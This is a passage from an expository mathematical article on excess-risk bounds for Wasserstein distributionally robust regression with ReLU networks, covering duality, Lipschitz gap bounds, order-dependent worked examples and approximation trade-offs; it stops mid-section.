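# How the ambiguity radius enters excess-risk bounds for Wasserstein distributionally robust regression with neural networks

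## Regression risk, Wasserstein balls and what an excess-risk bound says

Wasserstein distributionally robust regression fits a prediction rule to data whose distribution may be somewhat wrong. Ordinary regression picks the function with the smallest average loss on the sample. The robust method considers every distribution within a fixed distance of the sample's distribution and picks the function with the smallest worst-case average loss over them. This fixed distance is called the ambiguity radius, δ. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

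The method belongs to distributionally robust optimization, the study of decisions that perform well across a set of distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work considered every distribution with certain moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments, and such sets include implausible ones, so researchers later turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution of the sample. Setting the neighbourhood's radius to zero gives the ordinary, non-robust problem. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, analyse the method for neural networks that must learn a function of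 unknown shape.

### The regression problem

Each observation is a pair Z = (X, Y), where X is a vector of d inputs and Y is the number to predict. The model is

Y = f0(X) + noise,

with f0 an unknown target function and noise that averages zero at every value of X. Let P be the joint distribution of X and Y. A loss function puts a price on each error, for instance the absolute error |Y − f(X)| or its square. The nominal risk R_P(f) is the expected loss of f under P.

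Even the target has a positive nominal risk, because nobody can predict the noise. For the squared loss the split is exact:

R_P(f) = E[(f(X) − f0(X))²] + variance of the noise.

The raw risk is therefore a poor measure of how well f fits, so statisticians subtract the smallest risk among the competitors to get the excess nominal risk. Under the squared loss, if the competitors include f0, this equals the mean squared distance between f and f0.

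The learner does not know P and has only n independent draws from it. The empirical distribution P_n puts weight 1/n on each draw. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the function f with the smallest R_{P_n}(f), the average loss on the sample. Part of that function's low loss is due to accidents of the sample. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

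The candidates are ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The class NN(W, L, K) contains the networks of width at most W and depth at most L whose layer weight norms have a product of at most K. These networks are K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the input moves by a distance s, the output moves by at most K·s.

The target function need not be a network, but it needs some regularity, and the usual assumption is Hölder smoothness of order α. Here α = r + s, where r is a whole number and 0 < s ≤ 1. A function has smoothness α if its derivatives up to order r exist and are bounded, and those of order r differ between any two points x and x′ by at most a constant times ‖x − x′‖^s. For example, |x|^1.5 has smoothness 1.5 on the interval from −1 to 1. Its first derivative exists everywhere, but near zero that derivative grows like the square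 root of |x|, which is too fast for a second derivative to exist there.

A fitted network can differ from f0 for two reasons. The network class may contain no function close to f0, which causes approximation error, and n observations may not be enough to find the best function in the class, which causes estimation error.

### Distance as transport

Kuhn and colleagues explain the distance between two distributions with two piles of sand. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each spot in one pile to each spot in the other, so that the first pile ends up in the shape of the second. The Wasserstein distance of order k is the cost of the cheapest plan,

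W_k(P, Q) = min over plans of (E‖Z − Z′‖^k)^(1/k),

where Z is the starting point of a grain and Z′ its destination. In regression Z contains the response as well as the inputs, so a plan may change either.

Suppose all the mass of P sits at one point, and Q differs from P only in having a fraction ε of its mass at a distance D from that point. There is only one transport plan between them, so their Wasserstein distance of order k is the k-th root of ε·D^k, which is D·ε^(1/k). With ε = 0.01 and D = 1, the distance is 0.01 at k = 1, 0.1 at k = 2 and about 0.21 at k = 3, and it tends to D = 1 as k grows. *A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions* (Raghvendra, Shirzadian and Zhang, 2024) uses these numbers to show how a few outliers dominate the distance at higher orders. Shifting all of P by 0.01, by contrast, gives a distance of 0.01 at every order. The two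 changes therefore give the same distance at k = 1, but at k = 2 moving 1% of the mass by 1 gives ten times the distance of moving all of it by 0.01.

For any two distributions, W_k never decreases as k grows, because the k-th root of the mean k-th power of the distance moved never decreases under any transport plan. This textbook property also appears in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024). A ball of fixed radius can therefore only shrink as k grows. At radius 0.05, the distribution Q above lies inside the ball of order 1 but outside the ball of order 2. At k = ∞, the ball contains only distributions that the opponent can reach without moving any probability mass further than δ. Two bounds with the same δ but different k therefore concern opponents of unequal strength.

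### The worst-case risk and the robust estimator

The worst-case risk of f is its largest expected loss over the ball:

R_{P,k}(f;δ) = sup { R_Q(f) : W_k(P, Q) ≤ δ }.

*Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) gives a simple example. The training data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, but future data may fall anywhere between 0 and 2. A safe rule has loss 1 everywhere. A fragile rule has loss 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 100, from 1 onward. Ordinary training always yields the fragile rule, since no training point reaches 1.

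With a radius of 0.005, the opponent raises the fragile rule's risk the most by moving the mass closest to 1 up to 1. At order 1, the opponent can move the top tenth of the mass, which travels 0.05 on average, since 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The worst-case risk of the fragile rule is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, against 1 for the safe rule. At order 2, the opponent can move only about 4.2% of the mass, and the fragile rule's worst-case risk drops to 4.2. At order ∞, the opponent can move only 0.5%, and the worst-case risk is 0.5, which is lower than the safe rule's. So at the same radius, which rule has the lower worst-case risk depends on the order k.

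The learner cannot compute the ball around P, so training uses the ball around the sample distribution P_n instead. The robust estimator f̂ is the network in NN(W, L, K) with the smallest R_{P_n,k}(f;δ), and at δ = 0 this is ordinary training. The ball around P is still used to judge f̂.

### Three statements that share the name "guarantee"

Many papers on the subject promise a performance guarantee, and the term covers at least three claims of very different strength.

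The most common guarantee is an upper bound on the true risk. If P lies within distance δ of P_n, then P is one of the distributions in the maximisation, so the true risk is at most the training objective, R_P(f) ≤ R_{P_n,k}(f;δ), for every f at once. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) is an early source and bases its case for Wasserstein balls on this point. A Wasserstein ball of suitable radius around a finite sample contains P with high probability, whereas a Kullback–Leibler ball contains a continuous P with probability zero, because that divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. The bound can also hold when the ball does not contain P, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out, and it often holds at much smaller radii. For linear quantile regression, which predicts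 a chosen percentile of Y, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves the bound with a radius that shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

An upper bound of this kind can hold while the fit is poor, because it compares no function with any other. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, let Y = X without noise, and let the candidates be straight lines under the absolute loss with k = 1. Suppose the sample is so large that P_n and P practically coincide. If the opponent may move points anywhere in the plane, the worst-case risk of a line with slope a is its average loss plus δ·√(1 + a²). This is an instance of an identity that Kuhn and colleagues report for many linear models, in which the penalty is δ times the steepness of the loss. For slopes between 0 and 1 the best line runs through the centre of the data and has average loss (1 − a)/4. The robust method therefore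 minimises

(1 − a)/4 + δ·√(1 + a²).

At δ = 1 the training objective reaches its minimum of 1.22 at slope a ≈ 0.26. The true risk there is 0.185, so the upper bound holds by a wide margin. But the true line, with slope 1, has zero risk, and a flat line that ignores X has a risk of only 0.25. More data would not help, because the error comes from the size of the radius. In this example the error appears only above δ ≈ 0.35; below that, the robust method returns the true line.

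A different claim is that the worst-case risk on the sample is close to the worst-case risk in the population, uniformly over the class:

|R_{P,k}(f;δ) − R_{P_n,k}(f;δ)| ≤ Δ for every f in the class.

Lee and Raginsky prove a bound of this type for bounded losses on a bounded space. With high probability, the population value exceeds the sample value by at most δ^k plus terms that shrink like 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor. The bound does not imply a good fit either, since a class containing only constant functions easily satisfies it.

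Its use is as a step towards the strongest claim, that the fitted function is nearly as good as the best one available. The excess worst-case risk of f̂ is R_{P,k}(f̂;δ) minus the smallest worst-case risk that a benchmark class attains. Let g be the best function in the network class. Then

R_{P,k}(f̂;δ) ≤ R_{P_n,k}(f̂;δ) + Δ ≤ R_{P_n,k}(g;δ) + Δ ≤ R_{P,k}(g;δ) + 2Δ.

The outer steps use uniform closeness, and the middle step holds because f̂ minimises the objective on the sample. The excess risk relative to the network class is therefore at most 2Δ. If the benchmark is instead the class of α-smooth functions, the bound also includes the approximation error of the networks.

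One can also ask for a small excess nominal risk, with the ordinary expected loss under P as the yardstick. *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026) contains a short argument of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Suppose that P lies within δ of P_n in W_1 and that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that moving a distribution by δ changes the expected loss by at most L·δ. With g now the function of smallest nominal risk,

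R_P(f̂) ≤ R_{P_n,1}(f̂;δ) ≤ R_{P_n,1}(g;δ) ≤ R_{P_n}(g) + L·δ ≤ R_P(g) + 2L·δ.

The first inequality follows from the upper-bound guarantee, and the second from the minimising property of f̂. The last two follow from the steepness limit, and each adds L·δ to the bound. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the radius, but this does not prove that the error itself grows.

A predictor can have zero excess worst-case risk and still have positive excess nominal risk. In the example with straight lines, the line of slope 0.26 exactly minimises the worst-case risk among lines at δ = 1, so its excess worst-case risk in that class is zero, but its excess nominal risk is 0.185. Which of the two matters depends on why one uses an ambiguity radius.

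### Two reasons for wanting a radius

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with two situations in which the sample does not come from the distribution of interest. One is contaminated responses, where some recorded values of Y are wrong. The sample follows a corrupted distribution P, and the analyst wants a small loss under the clean distribution Q. If the corruption shifts one response in a hundred by 10 units, then by the mass-moving calculation Q is within Wasserstein distance 0.1 of P at order 1 and within 1 at order 2. A ball of that radius around P contains Q, so the worst-case risk over the ball is at least as large as the clean risk.

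When the target population shifts, every record may be accurate, but the analyst will use the fitted function on people or objects that differ from those in the sample. Lee and Raginsky call this domain drift. Here δ is the analyst's judgement of how far the new population may lie from the old one.

A Wasserstein ball suits moderate errors in a few responses or small errors in many, but it may not cover arbitrarily large ones. In the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, a fraction ε of the data may come from any distribution. Moving that fraction a distance D uses D·ε^(1/k) of the radius, and D can be arbitrarily large, so no finite radius is sure to cover the contamination. Kuhn and colleagues connect Huber's model with balls in total variation distance, which measures how much mass differs and ignores how far it has moved.

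A radius can also guard against the error of a small sample. If P itself is the distribution of interest, δ can then shrink to zero as n grows. Contamination and population shift do not shrink with n, so a radius that has to cover them must stay as large as they are, and any term in an error bound that increases with δ does not vanish as n grows.

A larger radius raises the worst-case risk of every function, including the best one, so this rise alone does not determine the excess risk. In the example with the safe and the fragile rule, a larger radius speeds up learning because the opponent can exploit training points that lie further from the danger zone. At order 1, with ten observations, the robust method chooses the safe rule with probability 0.65 if δ = 0.001 and 0.999 if δ = 0.005. In the example with straight lines, a larger radius instead causes a loss that remains however much data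 there is. For networks of limited size and steepness, fitted to n observations of a smooth function, does a larger δ slow learning, and by how much?

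## How far the worst-case risk can exceed the nominal risk

The radius δ affects learning by changing the risk of each function. For a fixed f, the worst-case risk R_{P,k}(f;δ) is never below the nominal risk R_P(f), because P itself lies in the ball. The difference, called the gap, is the most that the expected loss of f can increase when P is replaced by another distribution in the ball. The gap depends on how steeply the loss of f rises, where the data lie, and the order k.

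Write z = (x, y) for a data point and ℓ_f(z) = ℓ(f(x) − y) for the loss of f at that point.

### A price on transport

The worst-case risk is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, which no computer can try one by one. Strong duality turns it into a minimum over a single number. For a continuous loss, Liu and colleagues state it as

R_{P,k}(f;δ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γ·δ^k + E_P[φ_γ(Z)] },

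φ_γ(z) = sup over z′ of { ℓ_f(z′) − γ·‖z′ − z‖^k }.

The dual variable γ is a penalty per unit of transport cost, where moving a point a distance s has transport cost s^k. If the opponent faces this penalty instead of a fixed limit on transport, the problem separates across data points. For each point z, the opponent chooses the z′ that maximizes the loss minus the penalty, and φ_γ(z) is that maximum. The term γ·δ^k adds back the penalty for an opponent whose transport cost is exactly the limit δ^k.

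One half of the formula takes a single line. For any price γ and any plan that moves Z to Z′ within the budget,

E[ℓ_f(Z′)] = E[ℓ_f(Z′) − γ‖Z′ − Z‖^k] + γ·E‖Z′ − Z‖^k ≤ E_P[φ_γ(Z)] + γ·δ^k.

Every value of the dual multiplier gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The harder half of the theorem is that the smallest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) states the formula for the sample distribution. The loss must be measurable and have a sample average above minus infinity, but it need not be continuous.

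The fragile rule of the previous section shows the price at work. Its data are uniform between 0 and 1, its loss jumps from 0 to 100 at the point 1, the order is 1 and δ = 0.005. At price γ, moving a point that lies a distance u below 1 pays off if 100 − γu is positive. The mean of φ_γ is therefore 5000/γ for any price above 100, and the quantity to minimise is

0.005·γ + 5000/γ.

The minimum is 5 + 5 = 10 at γ = 1000, the same value as the direct count of movable mass. Setting γ to 500 or 2000 gives 12.5, a valid but loose upper bound.

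The optimal dual multiplier equals the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with δ. In this example the worst-case risk is 100·√(2δ), whose slope at δ = 0.005 is 1000. The slope grows without limit as δ shrinks to zero because the loss jumps, so no bound of the form "constant times δ" can hold for the fragile rule. For the gap between worst-case and nominal risk to be at most proportional to the radius, there must be some limit on how steeply the loss can rise.

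When k = ∞, there is no multiplier γ to choose, and the worst-case risk is the average, over the data, of the largest loss within distance δ of each point. When k is finite, an analyst can also fix γ and let it determine the radius, which gives a different family of estimators with their own bounds.

### The steepest slope as an upper limit

Let Lip(ℓ_f) be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the largest change in ℓ_f per unit of distance between any two data points. Take any plan that moves Z to Z′ with E‖Z′ − Z‖^k ≤ δ^k. Then

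E[ℓ_f(Z′)] − E[ℓ_f(Z)] ≤ Lip(ℓ_f)·E‖Z′ − Z‖ ≤ Lip(ℓ_f)·(E‖Z′ − Z‖^k)^(1/k) ≤ Lip(ℓ_f)·δ.

The first step applies the steepness limit to each point, the middle one is the inequality that keeps W_1 at or below W_k, and the last one is the budget. Hence

R_{P,k}(f;δ) − R_P(f) ≤ δ·Lip(ℓ_f).

Liu and colleagues prove this bound for k = 1, and *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives it for every order up to infinity. It holds at every radius and requires no smoothness. Duality gives a second proof for k = 1. When the dual variable γ equals Lip(ℓ_f), moving a data point never raises the loss by more than the transport penalty, so φ_γ equals ℓ_f and the dual objective exceeds the nominal risk by exactly γ·δ.

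For a network in NN(W, L, K) the constant is easy to bound. Liu and colleagues measure the distance between data points by the largest change in any coordinate. A move of size s then changes f(x) by at most K·s and y by at most s, so it changes the residual f(x) − y by at most (K + 1)·s. The gap is therefore at most

δ·Lip(ℓ)·(K + 1),

with Lip(ℓ) the steepness of the loss as a function of the residual, which is 1 for the absolute loss. With K = 10 and δ = 0.1, the opponent can add at most 1.1 to the mean absolute error.

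The size of the penalty depends on how distance is measured. For linear predictors with the absolute loss and k = 1, the inequality becomes an equality. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove this in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* when the distance is the sum of the changes in x and y. For a line of slope a, the penalty is then δ·max(|a|, 1). It is δ·√(1 + a²) with the Euclidean distance of the previous section and δ·(|a| + 1) with the largest-coordinate distance.

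In the earlier example, where Y = X without noise, these three penalties lead to different fits, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. Under the sum distance, all slopes from 0 to 1 have the same penalty, so the robust method returns the true line at every radius. Under the largest-coordinate distance, it returns the true line below δ = 0.25 and a flat line above. Under the Euclidean distance, the fitted line gradually flattens, starting near δ = 0.35.

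### When the steepness bound is exact

Liu and colleagues give two conditions under which the gap at order 1 equals δ·Lip(ℓ_f). One applies to unbounded data spaces and requires a point z0 from which the loss keeps rising at the maximal rate as z goes to infinity. The opponent then moves a small mass ε from near z0 a distance δ/ε, which uses up the budget. The gain is about ε·Lip(ℓ_f)·δ/ε = δ·Lip(ℓ_f), and the approximation becomes exact as ε tends to zero.

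Linear regression with the absolute loss meets this condition, and its gap is the same at every order k from 1 to ∞. Moving every point by δ in the direction that enlarges its residual raises every loss by the full δ·Lip(ℓ_f), and this shift is allowed even at k = ∞, where the ball is smallest.

Their other condition covers bounded spaces. It requires that the maximal slope occur between some point z0 and points at least a distance τ > 0 away, and that P give positive probability to every neighbourhood of z0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gap is again exactly δ·Lip(ℓ_f). This is too strong, because their proof uses the whole budget to move mass that lies ever closer to z0, and in a bounded space there may be too little of this mass to use up the budget.

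A small example shows the shortfall. Let the data be uniform between −1 and 0, let the data space run from −1 to 1, and let the loss be max(z, 0), which is the ReLU function itself. The loss rises with slope 1 from z0 = 0 to the point 1, and every neighbourhood of 0 contains data, so the condition holds. The best the opponent can do is to move the mass m nearest to 0 up to the point 1. This costs m + m²/2 and gains m. Setting the cost equal to δ gives

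gap = √(1 + 2δ) − 1,

which is 0.095 at δ = 0.1, where the lemma predicts 0.1. At large radii the lemma fails badly, since a loss that never exceeds 1 cannot have a gap above 1. The equality does hold in the limit of small δ. It also holds exactly if z0 carries enough probability by itself. A sample point has weight 1/n, so if its steepest partner lies at a distance D, the equality holds up to δ = D/n.

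The correction matters for networks because Liu and colleagues clip their networks' outputs at a level M that grows slowly with n. However far the opponent moves an input, the output then changes by at most 2M, so over long distances only moving the response y can keep raising the absolute loss, with slope 1. The condition for unbounded spaces requires the loss to rise over long distances at its steepest slope anywhere, which can be K + 1. For a clipped network, the true gap at order 1 therefore depends on how much data lies within reach of a steep part of the loss, and the bound with K + 1 may be pessimistic.

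For losses with a well-behaved gradient, Liu and colleagues quantify this dependence from below. Let G be the steepest slope found on the data, p the probability of the data points where it occurs, and h a limit on how fast the gradient changes with distance. An opponent can move only those points, each by δ/p, and this raises the risk by at least

δ·G − δ²·h/p.

The subtracted term accounts for moving points so far that the slope there may no longer be G. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, each of these points moves 10 units and the subtracted term equals h, which is at least ten times the gain unless G exceeds h. The lower bound is informative only when δ is below p·G/h.

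### Average slopes at higher orders

When k exceeds 1, long moves cost more than in proportion to their length, and the opponent has to spread the budget over more of the data. For a small displacement Δ of a data point,

ℓ_f(Z + Δ) ≈ ℓ_f(Z) + Δ·∇ℓ_f(Z),

where ∇ℓ_f is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, not the network's weights. The opponent wants E[Δ·∇ℓ_f(Z)] to be as large as possible subject to E‖Δ‖^k ≤ δ^k. Hölder's inequality, which bounds the mean of a product by the product of two power means, gives the maximum:

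δ·(E[‖∇ℓ_f(Z)‖^k*])^(1/k*), with 1/k + 1/k* = 1.

When distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, the gradient norm here is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. Moving each point in the direction of steepest increase in the loss, by a distance proportional to ‖∇ℓ_f‖^(k*−1), attains the maximum.

The exponent k* is infinite at k = 1, equals 2 at k = 2 and falls to 1 at k = ∞. Suppose the loss has slope 1 at 99% of the data points and slope 10 at the remaining 1%. The table lists the first-order gap per unit of radius and how far the opponent would move each kind of point.

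| Order k | Exponent k* | First-order gap ÷ δ | Move of a steep point | Move of an ordinary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 10 | 100·δ | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 7.1·δ | 0.71·δ |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.19 | 2.9·δ | 0.91·δ |
| ∞ | 1 | 1.09 | δ | δ |

At order 1, the gap between worst-case and nominal risk depends only on the 1% of the data where the loss is steepest. From order 2 on, it reflects an average slope over the whole distribution. At order ∞, each point can move only within its own neighbourhood, as in adversarial training, where an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount. A linear approximation is least accurate for the long moves that occur at low orders, so its error is larger there.

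Liu and colleagues bound the error of the first-order term, assuming that the gradient changes by at most H(z) times the distance to the power min(1, k − 1). For k above 2, the first-order term differs from the true gap between worst-case and nominal risk by at most δ² times a moment of H. For k between 1 and 2, the difference is at most δ^k times the largest value of H. The remainder is thus of order δ^min(2,k). The power is lower for k below 2 because the budget controls only the k-th moment of the displacement, so the mean squared displacement could be unlimited. When k is just above 1, the expansion is not very informative because δ^k is nearly as large as δ. For example, at k = 1.1 and δ = 0.01, δ^k is 0.0063.

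Similar results predate the neural-network setting. Gao and colleagues showed that when the radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows, robust training approaches ordinary training plus the gradient penalty above. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) derives the first-order behaviour of the optimal value as the radius shrinks, and Liu and colleagues follow its approach in their proof.

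*On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021) covers all orders k from 2 to ∞ for deep residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input. The remainder in its expansion is of order δ² uniformly over the weights, so a network that minimises the gradient-penalised risk has a worst-case risk within order δ² of the smallest possible, and vice versa. At k = ∞ the penalty is δ times the mean gradient norm, which suits training on small random batches because it is an average over data points.

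A gradient penalty would let the radius enter a bound through the average slope of the fitted network, which may be far below K. The main excess-risk bound of Liu and colleagues instead uses the steepness inequality with K, so its radius term is the same for every order k.

### The squared loss and linear regression

The squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant because its slope grows with the residual. For example, let the loss be z² for a scalar z with E z² = 1 under P, and let δ = 0.1.

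At k = 2 the dual formula gives the exact answer. For a price γ above 1, the expression z′² − γ(z′ − z)² is largest at z′ = γz/(γ − 1), where it equals γz²/(γ − 1). Averaging over z leaves the function

γ·δ² + γ/(γ − 1)

to minimise. The best price is γ = 1 + 1/δ = 11, and the value is 0.11 + 1.10 = 1.21, which is (1 + δ)². The opponent stretches every z by 10%. The slope of the loss is 2z, so the first-order term is 0.1·√(E[4z²]) = 0.2, and the remainder is 0.01. The lemma of Liu and colleagues allows a remainder of up to 0.02 here, because the gradient 2z changes at rate 2.

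The remainder of 0.01 also agrees with a second-order formula in Sauldubois (2026), *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*. The paper sharpens an earlier second-order upper bound by Bartl and colleagues into an exact expansion. For an expected loss in one dimension, the second-order term is δ²/2 times the mean of the curvature multiplied by the squared first-order displacement. With curvature 2 and displacement z, this is ½·0.01·2·1 = 0.01. The theorem does not cover this example, because it requires a loss that curves downwards, and regression losses usually curve upwards.

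At k = 1 the worst-case risk on an unbounded space is infinite for every positive radius. Moving a mass of 0.0001 by about 1000 units uses 0.1 of the radius and adds about 100 to the expected loss. Moving a smaller mass further can use the same 0.1 and add more, without limit. In the dual formula, the loss z′² grows faster than γ·|z′ − z| for every γ, so φ_γ is infinite. Chu shows that for linear regression with loss |residual|^a, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius if k < a, and finite at every radius otherwise.

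On a bounded space the worst-case risk at order 1 is finite, but it depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Suppose z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the space runs from −10 to 10. Moving mass from 1 to 10 raises the squared loss by 99 over a distance of 9, so the risk rises by 11 per unit of radius. At δ = 0.1 the gap between worst-case and nominal risk is 1.1, about five times the gap of 0.21 at order 2. If the space ran from −100 to 100, the order-1 gap would be 10.1.

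Linear regression with squared loss is the best-known case in which the worst-case risk has a closed form at any radius. Suppose the opponent may change the inputs but not the responses. For order 2, with coefficients β, residuals r_i on the n observations and ‖β‖_* the largest change in the prediction per unit change in x, the worst-case risk on the sample is

R_{P_n,2}(β;δ) = ( √(mean of r_i²) + δ·‖β‖_* )².

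Minimising this is the same as minimising the root mean squared residual plus a penalty, the radius δ times the norm ‖β‖_* of the coefficients. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate, ‖β‖_* is the sum of the absolute coefficients and the method is the square-root lasso, a standard tool for regressions with many inputs. The z² example is the same formula with z as the residual and ‖β‖_* = 1.

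Stefansson and colleagues extend the closed form to all orders k from 2 to ∞. Moving the input x_i by a distance t_i can raise the absolute residual |r_i| by up to t_i·‖β‖_*. The worst-case risk is the largest possible mean of (|r_i| + t_i·‖β‖_*)² over all distances t_i whose k-th power mean is at most δ. At k = ∞, every input can move by the full δ, and the method is adversarially trained linear regression.

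How much the order matters depends on how unequal the residuals are. If all of them are 1 or −1, with ‖β‖_* = 1 and δ = 0.1, the worst-case risk is 1.21 at every order from 2 upwards. If instead 99 of 100 residuals are zero and one is 10, the mean square is still 1. At order 2 the worst-case risk is also still 1.21, which the opponent reaches by using the entire budget to move the outlier by 1. At order 3 the risk is about 1.095, and at order ∞, where the outlier moves by only 0.1, it is 1.03.

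No such identity exists for general networks, because a network's slope varies across the input space. In linear regression, a given step changes the prediction by the same amount wherever the observation lies.

### Kinks and flat stretches

The expansion for k > 1 requires a gradient that changes gradually. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps at kinks, where a unit switches on or off. If the inputs have a density, almost no data point lies exactly on a kink, so the first-order term still exists. But the error bound no longer holds, because the worst-case perturbation can move nearby points across a kink into a steeper region.

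The loss max(z, 0) with data uniform between −1 and 0 isolates the effect. Its slope is zero at every data point, and the first-order term is therefore zero at every order above 1. The true gap at δ = 0.1 is 0.028 for k = 2. At the best price, about 1.84, every point within 0.136 of the kink moves 0.27 units to the right, and the other points stay where they are. For small radii the gap at order 2 works out at

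0.595·δ^(4/3).

This error shrinks faster than δ, so the first-order term is right in the limit, but it is much larger than the order δ² that a smooth loss would allow. If the gradient changed at rate 1, the error at δ = 0.1 would be at most 0.01. At Wasserstein order ∞, only points within 0.1 of the kink can cross it, and the error is 0.005. At order 1, the opponent can move a little mass all the way to the boundary of the space, and the error is the 0.095 computed earlier.

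The example also shows that the first-order term is not an upper bound, which is its more practical defect and one that Chu also stresses. Even in the smooth z² example, it gives a worst-case risk of 1.20 when the true one is 1.21. A network that fits its training data closely can have small slopes at the data points and steep slopes between them, which a gradient penalty measured only at the data points misses. A proof that needs an inequality valid for every function in the class must therefore use the steepness bound or control the remainder.

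Other work relaxes the smoothness requirement. The later version of the paper by Gao and colleagues, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2018), extends the link between robustness and regularisation to losses that are neither convex nor smooth, with neural networks among its examples. An and Gao prove generalization bounds for piecewise smooth losses, which can have kinks.

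### Certificates built from growth rates

Chu replaces both the largest slope and the local gradient with a rate Δ(z, t), the largest increase in loss that moving a data point z by a distance of at most t can produce. This rate is defined for any loss, including losses that jump or grow faster than linearly. Chu uses it to derive upper and lower bounds on the gap between the worst-case and nominal risk around a sample.

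The upper bound uses the largest rate over all sample points at each distance t, plotted against t^k. If F is the smallest concave curve that lies on or above this plot, the concave certificate is F(δ^k). Any transport plan with E‖Z′ − Z‖^k ≤ δ^k raises the risk by at most E[F(‖Z′ − Z‖^k)]. Because F is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds this by F(E‖Z′ − Z‖^k), which is at most F(δ^k).

The lower bound comes from an explicit perturbation of the sample. Each sample point gets the same transport budget, δ^k, and moving a fraction (δ/t)^k of its mass to a distance t ≥ δ uses exactly that budget. The gain is (δ/t)^k·Δ(z, t). Maximizing this gain over t for each point and averaging over the sample gives a lower bound on the true gap. Chu calls the underlying curve a star-shaped majorant. Both the upper and lower bounds fall as k grows, as does the gap itself, and for finite k they are either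 finite at every radius or infinite at every radius.

The fragile rule, whose Lipschitz constant is infinite, is a good test case. Suppose the sample has ten points at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with order 1 and δ = 0.005. The opponent's best move is to push the last point up to 1, which uses the whole budget and adds 10 to the risk. The concave certificate is also 10, so it is exact, while the lower bound is 2.1. At δ = 0.02 the opponent can move two points and add 20, but the concave certificate is 40.

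This looseness comes from applying the worst point's rate to the whole sample. For the squared loss with k = 2 and every z equal to 1 or −1, all points have the rate 2t + t², and the upper and lower bounds both equal the true gap of 0.21 at δ = 0.1. With 99 points at 0 and one at 10, the true gap is again 0.21, but the bounds only place it between 0.03 and 2.01. Chu's upper bound is always valid and is sharp when the sample points are similar, but a single outlier can make it about ten times too large.

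The exact rates are intractable for a deep network, so Chu bounds them layer by layer, using a concave curve for each layer called the adversarial score. For functions that level out, this can be tighter than the Lipschitz bound. A sigmoid has a maximal slope of ¼, so if its input shifts by 4, the Lipschitz bound on the change in its output is 1, while the adversarial score is 0.76.

A ReLU does not level out, so it can pass on a shift of any length t in full, and its score is t. Chaining the layers of a ReLU network gives the product of the weight norms times t, which is at most K·t for the class NN(W, L, K). Clipping the output at M lowers this bound to 2M, but only for moves longer than 2M/K, which is 1.4 units when K = 10 and M = 7. At smaller radii the layerwise score gives δ·K, the same as the Lipschitz bound.

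## Network size, the Lipschitz cap and approximation error

The gap between worst-case and nominal risk is at most δ·Lip(ℓ)·(K + 1), so a small Lipschitz cap K limits the effect of the radius δ. But a small K also excludes functions that may be needed to fit the target. An excess-risk bound must reflect the trade-off between the resulting approximation error and the size of the network class.

### From weight norms to slopes

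A network in the class computes

g(x) = A_L·σ(A_{L−1}·σ( … σ(A_0·x + b_0) … ) + b_{L−1}),

where the A_i are weight matrices, the b_i are bias vectors, and σ is the ReLU step, applied to each coordinate. The norm ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. It is also the largest factor by which A can enlarge the biggest coordinate of a vector. The cap K applies to the product

κ = ‖A_L‖ · max(‖(A_{L−1}, b_{L−1})‖, 1) · … · max(‖(A_0, b_0)‖, 1) ≤ K,

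where (A_i, b_i) is the weight matrix with the bias as an extra column.

If two inputs differ by at most s in every coordinate, multiplying them by A_0 gives vectors that differ by at most ‖A_0‖·s in every coordinate. Adding the same bias to both doesn't change the difference, and applying σ doesn't increase it. Repeating this for each layer shows that the outputs differ by at most ‖A_L‖·…·‖A_0‖·s, which is at most K·s.

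A network's maximum slope can be smaller than the product of its weight matrices' norms. For example, the network σ(x) + σ(−x) equals |x|, which has maximum slope 1, but its first matrix has norm 1 and its second has norm 2, so the product is 2. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2022) cites a result by Huster and colleagues that no network with a product below 2 represents |x| exactly.

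### Why a robust bound needs a cap

Suppose the target is zero everywhere, there is no noise, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute error. A network equals the target except for a triangular spike of height 1 at x = 0.5, which falls to zero within 0.001 on either side. The network's nominal risk is the area of the spike, 0.001.

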